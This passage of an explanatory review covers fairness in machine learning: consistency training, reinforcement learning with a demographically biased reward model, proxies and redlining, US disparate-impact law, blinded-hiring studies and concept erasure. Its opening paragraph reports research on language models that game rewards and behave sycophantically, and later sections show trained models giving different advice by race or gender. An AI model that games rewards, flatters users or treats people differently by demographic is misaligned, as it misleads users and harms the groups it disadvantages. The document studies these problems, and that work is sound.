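Consistency training also relies on the model behaving well on the clean prompt. If it doesn't, training can make the bad behavior consistent. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained 108 open models to misbehave and then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. The methods usually reduced reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. But they made sycophancy worse more often than better, and only 12% to 42% of runs reduced it, depending on the method. Africa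 and Mani argue that pressure to be consistent removes unstable misbehavior and reinforces misbehavior that is already stable. Because their models were trained to be sycophantic, the result is better evidence of the risk of a bad starting point than of how often ordinary models would get worse.

### When the reward depends on race or gender

For demographic cues, there may be no clean prompt whose answer the model could copy. If one user says "I'm a man" and another says "I'm a woman", neither prompt is neutral. The two answers can also differ harmlessly in pronouns or wording. The relevant property is *counterfactual invariance*, which means that changing the cue would not change the substance of the answer.

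*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies how reinforcement learning affects this property. The team, mostly at Meta, made 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race (Black or White) or gender (female or male). An AI model labeled 1,737 pairs "invariant", meaning both prompts should get the same answer, as with cooking instructions. It labeled 379 "dependent", such as a request for notable female or male filmmakers, and 466 "agnostic", where either approach is reasonable.

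The researchers started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and tuned it on 10,000 prompts that didn't mention people at all. They then trained it for 1,000 steps on the invariant pairs with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. For each prompt, the model writes 16 responses, and a reward model, a separate network trained on human preferences, scores them. GRPO converts each score r into

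(r − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation cover only the 16 responses to that prompt. Responses with positive values become more likely and the others less likely.

Demir and colleagues used a reward model, Skywork, whose scores depend on the demographics mentioned in the prompt. When they scored the same response under both prompts of a pair, it scored on average 0.243 points higher if the prompt mentioned a White person and 0.236 points higher if it mentioned a man.

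GRPO cancels a constant preference of this kind, because adding the same amount to all 16 scores raises their mean by that amount, but it doesn't cancel a preference among the responses. Suppose general mortgage advice scores 5 whether the user is a man or a woman, while advice that dwells on career breaks scores 6 for a woman and 4 for a man. With just these two responses, GRPO gives the career-break advice +1 under the woman's prompt and −1 under the man's, even if 0.236 is added to both of the man's scores. The model therefore learns to give women the career-break advice and men the general advice.

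Skywork has this second kind of preference too. Responses the model wrote for White users scored 0.331 higher under the White prompt than under the Black one. For responses written for Black users, the difference was only 0.153. Half the gap between these figures, about 0.09, is the bonus a response gets for being scored under the prompt it was written for. For gender, the bonus was about 0.15. The model wrote these responses before any reinforcement learning, so it must already have been answering the two groups slightly differently, and GRPO then rewarded it for doing so.

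### Four objectives

Demir and colleagues compared plain GRPO with four modified versions. Below, x and x′ are the two prompts, and y and y′ are responses to them.

Response Matching feeds the model the response written so far under both prompts and penalizes any difference between the two sets of next-word probabilities. This is the most literal version of invariance, and it penalizes even harmless differences, such as different pronouns.

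Reward Symmetrization scores each response under both prompts and uses the average. Before a response is scored under the other prompt, a program τ swaps its demographic words, changing "she" to "he", for example, but leaving phrases like "Black Friday" unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that averaging can favor a response with unequal scores. A response that scores 10 and 2 averages 6, which beats a response that scores 5 under both prompts.

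Reward Expectation Matching penalizes the squared gap between the average reward for responses to x and the average for responses to x′. However, reward models are trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so their scores need not be on the same scale across prompts. A gap between the averages may therefore come from how the reward model scores each prompt rather than from a difference in the responses.

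Transformed Reward Expectation Matching removes that problem by scoring both sets of responses under the same prompt. It minimizes

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²,

where E is an average over the model's responses. Any constant that the reward model adds to a prompt now cancels. If the model writes the same responses for both people, apart from the swapped words, both terms are zero.

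Equal average rewards don't imply equal answers, because the reward model can give two quite different responses the same reward. Even a perfect score on this objective therefore wouldn't guarantee counterfactual invariance.

### What happened to the bias

Plain GRPO made the model more helpful and more biased. Among the five trained models, it had the largest gap between groups on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. It also had the lowest accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment. All four modified objectives reached a similar reward on prompts that mention no people and slowed the growth of the bias, but none prevented it. Reward Expectation Matching, for instance, finished with a much larger DiscrimEval gap than the starting model's.

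Response Matching did well on the forced-choice tests but poorly on open-ended answers. When asked how to reach a long-term savings goal, it gave a White user general advice after stating that race "has no bearing". Its answer to a Black user began in much the same way, but then recommended Black-led institutions, churches and mentors. In another pair, it described a male change-management executive's job as managing the human side of change and a female executive's job as having "a focus on gender inclusivity and equality".

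The next-word probabilities in that second pair were almost the same under the two prompts, with a divergence of 0.007, but the finished texts diverged by 0.26. Small differences accumulate over a long answer. If one prompt raises the chance of a demographic remark by half a percentage point at each of 400 words, about 87% of answers will contain at least one extra remark. In a test answered with a single letter, the difference has only one chance to appear.

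BBQ, another multiple-choice test, missed the problem altogether. On BBQ, even the plain GRPO model seemed less biased than the starting model.

Transformed Reward Expectation Matching had the best open-ended scores. When users asked how to help a White or a Black grandmother choose a Medicare plan, the model trained with this method gave similar advice, and its answers scored 95 out of 100. The model trained with plain GRPO, whose answers scored 47, told the user asking about a Black grandmother to seek "culturally competent" support and search for a "Black Medicare navigator".

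These scores measure invariance only indirectly, because the three AI judges that produced them each saw one answer at a time and had to imagine the answer to the other person. The judges gave identical ratings 81% of the time on the invariant pairs, but mostly because nearly all ratings were high. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect.

The best objective also did less well in a more realistic setting. When the researchers added dependent prompts and prompts without people to the training data, and applied the objectives only to the invariant pairs, the DiscrimEval gap ended at the same level as under plain GRPO, though the open-ended answers still improved. When they trained on invariant pairs alone, doubling the penalty's weight lowered the DiscrimEval gap further but also reduced helpfulness and the judges' scores.

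The study covers one small model, one reward model and two demographic comparisons. Its explanation should apply more widely, since any reward model that prefers different answers for different groups creates this kind of incentive.

### What finitely many examples can settle

Pant and colleagues prove that training on finitely many versions of a request can't guarantee the same behavior on the other versions unless the architecture enforces it. They call this the finite-coverage lemma.

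The proof uses an arbitrary version that wasn't in the training set. Its tokens differ from those of all the trained versions, so the network receives a different input. Nothing in the architecture forces the output to be the same.

This means only that training doesn't guarantee invariance. A trained model may still have it. Someone who has solved a hundred multiplication problems might have learned to multiply or might get the next one wrong, and we can't tell which from the hundred answers alone. Pant and colleagues overlook this distinction in the proof of their main theorem. They say that a model isn't guaranteed to treat the new version like the old ones, then conclude that it fails to, which doesn't follow. In their small experiment, two models refused the harmful requests under all five attacks.

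In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the models generalized to new wordings when the suggestion stayed in front of the answer options. Training worked about as well on those wordings as on ones like those in the training data. The models mostly didn't generalize to suggestions placed after the options. The lemma is consistent with either result, and only testing could have shown which to expect.

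The lemma also assumes perfect behavior on the trained versions, which training does not always achieve in practice. In Gupta and colleagues' test set, even suggestions in the trained position kept up to a fifth of their harmful influence.

### A theorem about undoing a shuffle

A model could become insensitive to the order of a list by internally rearranging every list into a standard order. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* proves that one class of transformer, whatever its weights, can't reconstruct a list from a shuffled copy and a description of the shuffle, which seems like an easier version of the same task.

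The class consists of decoder-only, attention-only transformers, which stack attention layers with a causal mask and omit the layers that ordinary language models use to process each token separately. Undoing any shuffle that changes the order requires moving at least one item to an earlier position. Under a causal mask, nothing computed at an earlier token can depend on a later one, so these transformers can't undo the shuffle, however many layers they have. Adding the omitted layers probably wouldn't help, since they don't move information between tokens, but the theorem doesn't cover transformers that include them.

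The result no longer holds if the mask is removed, because two layers are then enough. Two layers are also enough with the mask in place if the input ends with blank "scratch" tokens, one for each item in the list. Because these tokens come last, they can attend to the whole list and rebuild it in the right order. The researchers also trained small models on lists of ten items, and the model did no better than guessing with the mask but was almost perfect without it.

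They conjecture that a language model can use the tokens it writes while reasoning as scratch space. That would fit the earlier finding that models that reason at length are the least sensitive to the order of answer options, although reasoning could help in other ways.

The theorem also doesn't rule out order invariance within the class of models it covers, because a model can be invariant without undoing a shuffle. For example, an attention layer whose scores are all zero gives the last token a plain average of the whole input. Such a model treats its input as a bag of words and would process language poorly, but it is exactly invariant, and training could in principle produce a better invariant model.

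### Does reducing one bias increase others?

Training against one bias might also affect biases that nobody was measuring. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four debiasing techniques to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of 160 experiments, they targeted one kind of bias (race, gender, religion or profession) and then measured all four.

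They used StereoSet, a benchmark that follows a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" with a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated continuation. Its overall score is

L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50,

where L is how often the model prefers a meaningful continuation to the unrelated one, and S is how often it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, both in percent. A model with L = 90 and S = 60 scores 72. If debiasing brings S to 50 but lowers L to 70, the score falls to 70, even though the model no longer favors stereotypes.

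The targeted score improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments. Of the scores for untargeted biases, 31.5% got significantly worse. Techniques aimed at race, for example, lowered the race score by 1.7 points on average and the profession score by 3.2.

The score combines bias with coherence, so some of these declines may mean that the model became less coherent rather than more prejudiced. But Chand and colleagues also found many cases where stereotyping fell in the targeted category and rose in others. They suggest that the model's representations of race, religion, gender and profession overlap, so changing one disturbs the others. The religion results are the least certain because they come from only 78 examples.

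BiasEdit is the only one of the four techniques that changes the model's weights. Two others subtract a "bias direction" from the model's internal numbers as it runs, and the fourth adds an instruction to the prompt. BiasEdit reduced stereotyping on its target most often, in 72.5% of runs, but its effects varied the most. The experiments didn't include reinforcement learning or full fine-tuning, so they don't show how often objectives like those of Demir and colleagues would have the same side effects.

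## Does hiding a protected attribute stop a model from acting on it?

A lender that doesn't want its model to use race can leave race out of the model's input. This takes no special architecture or extra training, and unlike consistency training, it guarantees that the model doesn't use race explicitly. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call this approach *fairness through unawareness*, under which an algorithm counts as fair as long as it doesn't explicitly use any protected attribute to make decisions.

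As with the masked résumé, changing only the hidden field cannot change the decision. But two real applicants of different races usually differ in other ways too, and the guarantee doesn't cover those differences.

### Redundant encoding

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, describe how a decision maker can get around the hiding of a protected attribute by using a *redundant encoding*, which is other data that carry the same information. In their example, deleting the fields for a man's sex and the sex he is interested in from his Facebook profile almost surely doesn't hide that he is gay, because researchers in an earlier study could predict whether a man was gay from the stated preferences of his male friends. A redundant encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows it exists.

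In redlining, a much older case, banks refused or limited services in certain neighborhoods, generally because the residents were people of color or poor. A bank could do this without recording any applicant's race. A model can do the same without anyone intending it if a person's neighborhood helps predict the decisions in its training data.

Suppose a lender has approved 60% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B. The groups are equally large, and there are two neighborhoods, one mostly A and one mostly B. Neighborhood matches group for 90% of people, and within each group it made no difference to past approvals. The past approval rate in the A neighborhood was therefore 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%, and in the B neighborhood it was 42%. A model that sees only the neighborhood and reproduces these rates will approve

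- group A: 0.9 × 58% + 0.1 × 42% = 56.4%
- group B: 0.1 × 58% + 0.9 × 42% = 43.6%

So 12.8 of the original 20 points of difference remain, although the group was never an input.

In general, if neighborhood matches group for a share q of people, the remaining gap is (2q − 1)² times the original gap. It disappears at q = 0.5, where neighborhood gives no information about group, and is 19.2 points at q = 0.99. A model with many inputs can also combine several weak proxies into a strong one, so deleting the most obvious proxy may not help much.

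The gap can even grow if the lender uses a cutoff to turn predictions into yes-or-no decisions, as lenders often do. If this lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of approval is above 50%, it approves the whole A neighborhood and nobody in the B neighborhood. It then approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B, a gap of 80 points, which is four times the gap in the training data.

The formula also shows that a proxy does this damage only if there is a past gap to transmit. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, found something similar in experiments on seven datasets. They removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, changed some of the group's favorable labels to unfavorable, and made the proxies stronger or weaker. They tested the models on unaltered data. Removing people led to less discrimination than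 they had expected from earlier work, while proxies combined with biased labels could be far more harmful.

### Direct use, proxies and equal outcomes

Whether the lender has failed depends on what it wanted. If it wanted no direct use of the attribute, deleting the field was enough. If it wanted no use of proxies, it also has to keep the model from using the neighborhood or anything else that stands in for the group. If it wanted equal outcomes (demographic parity), it needs the same approval rate in both groups.

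A lender can reach one of these targets and miss the others. If it stops using neighborhood and decides only on income, which it considers legitimate, approval rates will still differ between groups with different incomes. It could equalize outcomes by checking each applicant's group and approving exactly half of each group, but then it would be using the protected attribute directly. Equal rates also don't guarantee equal treatment. Kilbertus (2021) points out in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* that an employer could satisfy demographic parity by interviewing the best-qualified 10% of one group and the least-qualified 10% of the other.

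There is also a tension between equal outcomes and the reason for hiding the attribute. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, describe the most accurate predictor that achieves demographic parity without seeing the attribute. Building on a result by Divol and Gaucher, they explain that it implicitly infers the attribute, using the quantity

Δ(x) = P(A | x) / p_A − P(B | x) / p_B.

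Here P(A | x) is the probability that someone with features x belongs to group A, and p_A is that group's share of the population. In the lending example, Δ is 1.6 for residents of the A neighborhood and −1.6 for residents of the B neighborhood. This predictor never receives group membership as an input, but its output depends partly on how likely a person is to belong to group A.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

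US law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which covers intentional discrimination and decisions based explicitly on a protected attribute, from *disparate impact*, which covers neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. Kilbertus links unawareness to avoiding disparate treatment and demographic parity to avoiding disparate impact, but neither match is exact.

A lender that deliberately uses neighborhood as a stand-in for race can be liable for disparate treatment, even if race is not an input. A gap in outcomes doesn't by itself prove unlawful disparate impact. Under the test that used to apply to credit, a practice with unequal effects was lawful if it served a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet in a less discriminatory way (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026).

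Federal hiring guidelines issued in 1978 use the rule of thumb that a gap deserves scrutiny if the lower group's selection rate is less than four fifths (80%) of the higher group's. The model in the lending example would draw scrutiny by that measure, since 43.6% is about 77% of 56.4%.

Federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact since President Trump's executive order of April 2025. In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact (Dorsey & Whitney, 2025). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the disparate impact test from its credit rules, effective July 21, 2026. Venable notes that under the new rule, using neutral criteria as proxies still counts as disparate treatment. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons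 Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

But disparate impact remains part of the law. Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main statute on employment discrimination. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* explains that it therefore stands unless Congress or the Supreme Court removes it. Workers can still sue, and state laws still apply. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections. For credit, the dispute is over whether the federal statute covers disparate impact at all. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit that two organizations filed on October 29 against the CFPB's rule.

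Opponents of disparate impact argue that it pushes companies into using race. The Justice Department made this argument in a June 2026 opinion that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. The opinion is not a court ruling, and the law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that it binds only the EEOC. The Mortgage Bankers Association makes a similar argument in its suit against a New Jersey rule, according to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026).

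The mathematics partly supports this argument, since the most accurate way to equalize outcomes depends on knowing or guessing people's groups. But disparate-impact law doesn't require exact equality, and companies can often reduce a gap without considering any individual's race. For example, an employer might drop a test that screens out one group and doesn't predict performance.

### What happened when people were blinded

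Employers have also hidden information from human decision makers, and economists have studied the results.

In the 1970s and 1980s, many American orchestras began holding auditions behind a screen. Some also laid carpet so that the jury couldn't hear a woman's shoes, which could have revealed her sex despite the screen. In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) used records from eight orchestras to compare how the same musicians did with and without a screen. They reported that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50%.

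The evidence is weaker than the study's fame suggests. Goldin and Rouse acknowledged that some of their estimates were imprecise and that the screen seemed to hurt women in semifinal rounds. In the raw totals, women did worse behind a screen than without one. Goldin and Rouse suggested that screens had encouraged weaker female candidates to audition, which is why they compared each musician's own results with and without a screen. In 2019 the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen and the statistician Andrew Gelman argued that the results were too noisy to support the headline claim.

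When a screen hides a musician, the jury can still hear the music, which is what it needs to judge. Details on a résumé, though, can affect how an employer reads the rest of it. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports an experiment with France's public employment service and about 1,000 firms. For randomly chosen vacancies, the service removed names, addresses and other identifying details from the résumés it sent.

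In a hiring experiment, hiding applicants' names and addresses hurt the people it was supposed to help. The chance of an interview fell from about 1 in 10 to about 1 in 22 for immigrants, their children and residents of deprived neighborhoods, and rose from about 1 in 8 to about 1 in 6 for other applicants. The researchers offer two explanations. Participation was voluntary, and the firms that joined tended to already treat minority applicants relatively well. These firms may also have been making allowances, such as judging an employment gap less harshly if the applicant came from a deprived neighborhood, which they couldn't do without the name and address. The experiment therefore doesn't show what anonymity would do at firms that discriminate.

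"Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on the initial application form, partly to help Black men, who are more likely to have a record. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. Employers that asked about records called back 63% more applicants without a record than with one. At employers that had asked about records before the laws, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more afterward.

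The likely explanation is that employers who could no longer see the record guessed it from race. This is redundant encoding in reverse, with the protected attribute serving as the proxy for the hidden one. The laws may also have reduced employment, but this is less certain. Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, estimated that the laws lowered employment among young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points. After correcting errors in how that study coded the laws, Burton and Wasser found a similar effect in the same survey but no clear effect in a larger one.

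### The auditing problem

To find out whether its approval rates differ by race, the lender needs to know applicants' races, which it decided not to collect. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, note that the usual measures of group fairness all need this information, but privacy and credit laws often restrict collecting it.

An auditor might use a proxy instead, but Wang and colleagues warn that this can make the bias look larger or smaller than it is. In the lending example, an auditor who knows only neighborhoods would compare approval rates of 58% and 42% and report a gap of 16 points, but the model's true gap between the groups is 12.8. If loan officers instead made the decisions by looking at each applicant's group, approving 60% of A and 40% of B, the neighborhood rates would still be 58% and 42%. The auditor would again report 16 points,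 but the true gap would be 20. The auditor can't tell from the neighborhood rates whether the decisions came from a model that never saw the group or from officers who relied on it.

US employers may soon report less of this data. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report their workers' sex, race and ethnicity to the EEOC each year. In July, the agency voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement, arguing that the data is unnecessary for enforcement and that collecting it may promote discrimination (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*).

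One way around the problem is to give the attribute to the auditor but not to the model. Dwork and colleagues observe that an auditor can certify a classifier as fair using data the classifier never receives. Kilbertus goes further, using *secure multi-party computation*, a cryptographic technique that lets several parties compute a result together without sharing their data. Applicants submit their sensitive information encrypted, and the lender keeps its model secret. A regulator can still check whether the model meets a fairness criterion and later verify that a particular decision came from the model it checked.

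The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows for such audits. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, to look for biases in their data that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. They may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't be adequate. They must limit who has access to the sensitive data, may not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act, would have extended this permission to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them. Ceccon and colleagues complain that the rules don't define how providers should detect and correct bias.

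### Deciding which paths to cut

Deleting a field removes only one route from the attribute to the decision. A *causal diagram* shows the others by drawing an arrow from each cause to its effects. If group membership influences where people live, the lending example contains the path

group → neighborhood → decision.

An unaware model has no arrow running straight from group to decision, but this path remains.

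Kusner and colleagues use such diagrams to define *counterfactual fairness*. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ_a = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ_a′ = y | x, a) for every decision y and every other group a′.

Here x is everything in the application except the group, Ŷ_a is the person's decision given their actual group a, and Ŷ_a′ is the decision they would have received in group a′. To compute Ŷ_a′, an analyst uses the person's data to estimate background factors that the group doesn't influence, changes the group, and recalculates everything that depends on it, which may include the neighborhood. The unaware lender would pass a test that changes only the group field, but fail this one.

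Kusner and colleagues also show that hiding an attribute can create unfairness. In their example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a driver's taste for red cars is X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of this group and 0 for others, and U is aggressiveness. Accident risk is U, which the insurer can't observe. If half of drivers belong to the group, and U has variance 1 and is unrelated to A, the best linear prediction of risk from X alone is 0.8X plus a constant. An insurer using this prediction will charge group members 0.8 units more on average for the same accident risk. If the insurer also knows each driver's race, it can compute X − A = U and charge everyone according to their risk, but fairness through unawareness forbids using race as a direct input.

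Counterfactual fairness can also be guaranteed by design. Kusner and colleagues prove that a decision rule is counterfactually fair if the protected attribute doesn't influence any of its inputs, directly or indirectly. The proof assumes that the causal diagram is correct. In practice, few facts about a person are entirely unaffected by race or sex.

Some of that influence may be acceptable. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of women than men, but women had applied to more competitive departments. After adjusting for department, researchers found that women had a slightly higher chance of admission. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, 2017) call department choice a *resolving variable* if one accepts its effect on admissions as non-discriminatory. They then look for paths from sex to the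 decision that no resolving variable blocks. The diagram can't determine whether department choice should count as resolving. Someone who thinks hostile departments drove women away might say it shouldn't.

Statistics alone can't show which paths exist, either. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two causal diagrams, only one of which has an unblocked path, can produce exactly the same data, so no criterion that uses only the data, including demographic parity, can always distinguish them.

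They also work out when deleting a proxy is enough. Deletion works if the proxy doesn't influence any of the model's other inputs. Otherwise its influence can return through them. For example, if poor schools in one neighborhood lower its residents' test scores by 5 points, a model that sees only the scores still penalizes people for living there. A model that also sees the neighborhood can add the 5 points back. In their linear version, a test score is

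X = αA + βP + N,

where A is the protected attribute, P is the proxy and N is everything else. If the model's output is λ_P·P + λ_X·X, changing the proxy by one unit changes the output by λ_P + λ_X·β. Setting λ_P = −λ_X·β makes this zero, so the proxy has no overall effect, but the model has to receive P to make the correction.

The same condition applies to removing names from résumés. If earlier employers rejected an applicant because of her name, the name has already affected her work history, and deleting it from her résumé won't undo that effect.

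Researchers disagree about how much the causal approach adds. Rosenblatt's *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that any counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes an algorithm that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this.

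It can also be unclear what the counterfactual means. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone must first choose which alternative worlds to consider. Kilbertus gives the example of a pregnant woman whose job application an employer rejects. If we ask what would have happened had she been a man, we might imagine that she was born male or that she only seemed male to the recruiter. In either case, it is unclear what to do about the pregnancy. Changing the name on her application is much easier to define and test, but it measures only how this employer reacts to the name.

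## Can a protected attribute be erased from a model's internal representation?

Deleting race from a lender's data leaves proxies for race in place. A more thorough method is to convert all the lender's data about an applicant into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, that doesn't reveal the applicant's race. Researchers use the term *concept erasure* for removing this kind of information from a representation that a model has already learned.

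Let A be the applicant's group and Z the representation. If Z is statistically independent of A, every value of Z is equally common in both groups. Any classifier that receives only Z then approves both groups at the same rate, so it satisfies demographic parity even if its designer wants to discriminate. Independence is also necessary for this guarantee, because if some values of Z are more common in one group, a classifier that approves exactly the applicants with those values will favor that group.

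Even a small leak of information about A can allow a 12-point gap in approval rates. If two groups are equally large and a classifier approves 56% of one and 44% of the other, its decision reveals only about 0.01 bits about an applicant's group. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) proves that an upper limit on the mutual information between Z and A also limits the gap in approval rates that any classifier can produce. As with the data-processing inequality, this holds only if the classifier receives only Z.

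### Training against an adversary

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, consider a company that sells representations of people's data to buyers whose intentions it doesn't know. Their system, LAFTR, trains two neural networks against each other. An encoder produces Z, and an adversary h guesses the group, 0 or 1, from Z. The adversary's score is

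P(h = 0 | A = 0) + P(h = 1 | A = 1) − 1,

which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect guessing. Training pushes the adversary to raise this score and the encoder to lower it. The encoder also has to keep enough information to reconstruct the original data or perform a task.

A classifier's unfairness, measured as the gap in approval rates between the two groups, can't exceed the best possible adversary's score, because any classifier can be turned into an adversary whose score equals that gap. Suppose a classifier approves 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0. An adversary that guesses "group 1" for everyone the classifier approves and "group 0" for everyone else guesses correctly for 90% of each group and scores 0.8, the same as the gap in approval rates.

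The theorem is exact, but it applies only to the best possible adversary. LAFTR's adversary is a network trained in small steps, alternating with the encoder. If it scores 0.05, a better adversary might score 0.8 on the same representation. Without a way to rule this out, the trained representation has only empirical support.

In an experiment with medical records, Madras and colleagues trained a separate classifier to guess from LAFTR's representation whether a patient was over 70. It was right 76.1% of the time, compared with about 74% for always giving the more common answer and 78.7% with an ordinary representation. Some of this leakage is expected because they trained this version of LAFTR to equalize error rates between the groups, which doesn't require the representation to be fully independent of age.

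### What a fresh classifier can recover

Two adversarial systems from 2019 and 2020 seemed to do much better. Their developers reported that they had removed almost all information about gender from representations of Adult, a dataset of 1994 US census records, because new classifiers trained on those representations predicted gender poorly. Gupta and colleagues repeated the test after adding standard scaling, a routine step before training a classifier that subtracts each feature's average and divides by its standard deviation. Gender then became very easy to predict, even for classifiers no more complex than the original adversary. Some of the representations led to larger gaps in decisions between groups than a model trained without any fairness measures.

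Scaling can't add information, so the representations must have contained gender all along. This can happen when the groups differ by an amount too small for training to pick up. If a number is 5.0001 for women and 5.0002 for men, a network may barely respond to the difference, but scaling moves the values far apart.

LAFTR had a milder version of the problem. Gupta and colleagues found that some of its representations led to fair decisions with simple classifiers but unfair ones with neural networks or random forests. The problem was already known in research on text. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Elazar and Goldberg for the point that a classifier trained afterward may still recover an attribute that adversarial training was supposed to remove.

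### Exact erasure for linear classifiers

Exact erasure is possible if the guarantee has to cover only linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation plus a constant. LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, gives every group the same mean while changing the representation as little as possible. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) summarizes their main result, which is that linear erasure is perfect only when the groups' means are equal.

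A linear model with weights w and bias b gives a group an average score of w·m + b, where m is the group's mean representation. If the groups have equal means, their average scores are equal too, whatever the weights. The usual training losses are convex, so spreading a group's scores around their average can't reduce the group's expected loss. A linear model trained to predict group membership therefore can't achieve a lower loss than the best model that gives everyone the same score. This holds exactly for the data used to compute the means and approximately for new data.

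A nonlinear classifier can identify the group perfectly even when both groups have the same mean. Suppose the representation is a pair of binary digits. Members of group A have (0, 0) or (1, 1), members of group B have (0, 1) or (1, 0), and the two possibilities are equally common in each group. Both groups have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so LEACE leaves the representation unchanged. A linear model trained in the usual way will give everyone a 50% chance of belonging to group A, which is no better than guessing. But a classifier that checks whether the two digits are equal is right every time. This pattern is called XOR, and it is the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of the secret bit and key.

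The example also shows that equal means don't guarantee demographic parity, even for linear scores. The sum of a person's two digits has the same average in both groups. But if a lender approves everyone whose sum is above 1.5, it approves only people with (1, 1), who make up half of group A and none of group B.

### The limits of perfect erasure

Stopping every classifier requires full independence between Z and A. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* asks how much other information can survive this. If X is the original representation and Z is independent of A, then

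I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A).

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about X that remains once the group is known, so Z can retain at most the information in X that the group does not provide.

The analysis assumes finitely many possible representations, each occurring in only one group. Suppose each of two equally large groups has four equally common representations. Identifying one of the eight takes three bits, including one for the group. A designer can pair each representation in group A with a different one in group B and pass on only the pair's number. This keeps the other two bits, the most the bound allows, and reveals nothing about the group.

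The pairing works because the paired representations are equally common. If one made up 40% of group A and its partner 10% of group B, the pair's number would be evidence of which group a person belongs to. The study uses *couplings*, which match one probability distribution to another, to handle unequal frequencies. To build a coupling, the designer needs to know how common each representation is in each group. With real data, the designer has to estimate these frequencies from a sample, so the guarantee is only approximate.

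Keeping the maximum number of bits doesn't ensure that they are useful either. If the pairing happens to match accountants in one group with nurses in the other, an employer can no longer tell those accountants from those nurses.

### Nonlinear erasure in practice

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train an encoder to reduce HSIC, a measure of dependence between the representation and the attribute. To compute it, they apply many smooth functions to each and check whether any of the results are correlated. In the XOR example, the product (z₁ − ½)(z₂ − ½) is positive for everyone in group A and negative for everyone in group B, so HSIC detects the dependence even though the groups have equal means. With a suitable family of functions, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent.

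But Obliviator computes HSIC from a finite sample, and its training reduces HSIC without guaranteeing that it reaches zero. The evidence that Obliviator works is therefore empirical. Akbari and colleagues remove the attribute over several rounds so that they can measure how much useful information is lost at each level of erasure.

Simai and colleagues compared Obliviator with their own method on Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies labeled with gender and one of 28 professions. They removed gender from the representations that four language models produced, then trained new classifiers to predict gender and profession. A classifier that always guessed "male" would be right 53.7% of the time.

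| Language model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, Obliviator | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 56–61% | about 74% |
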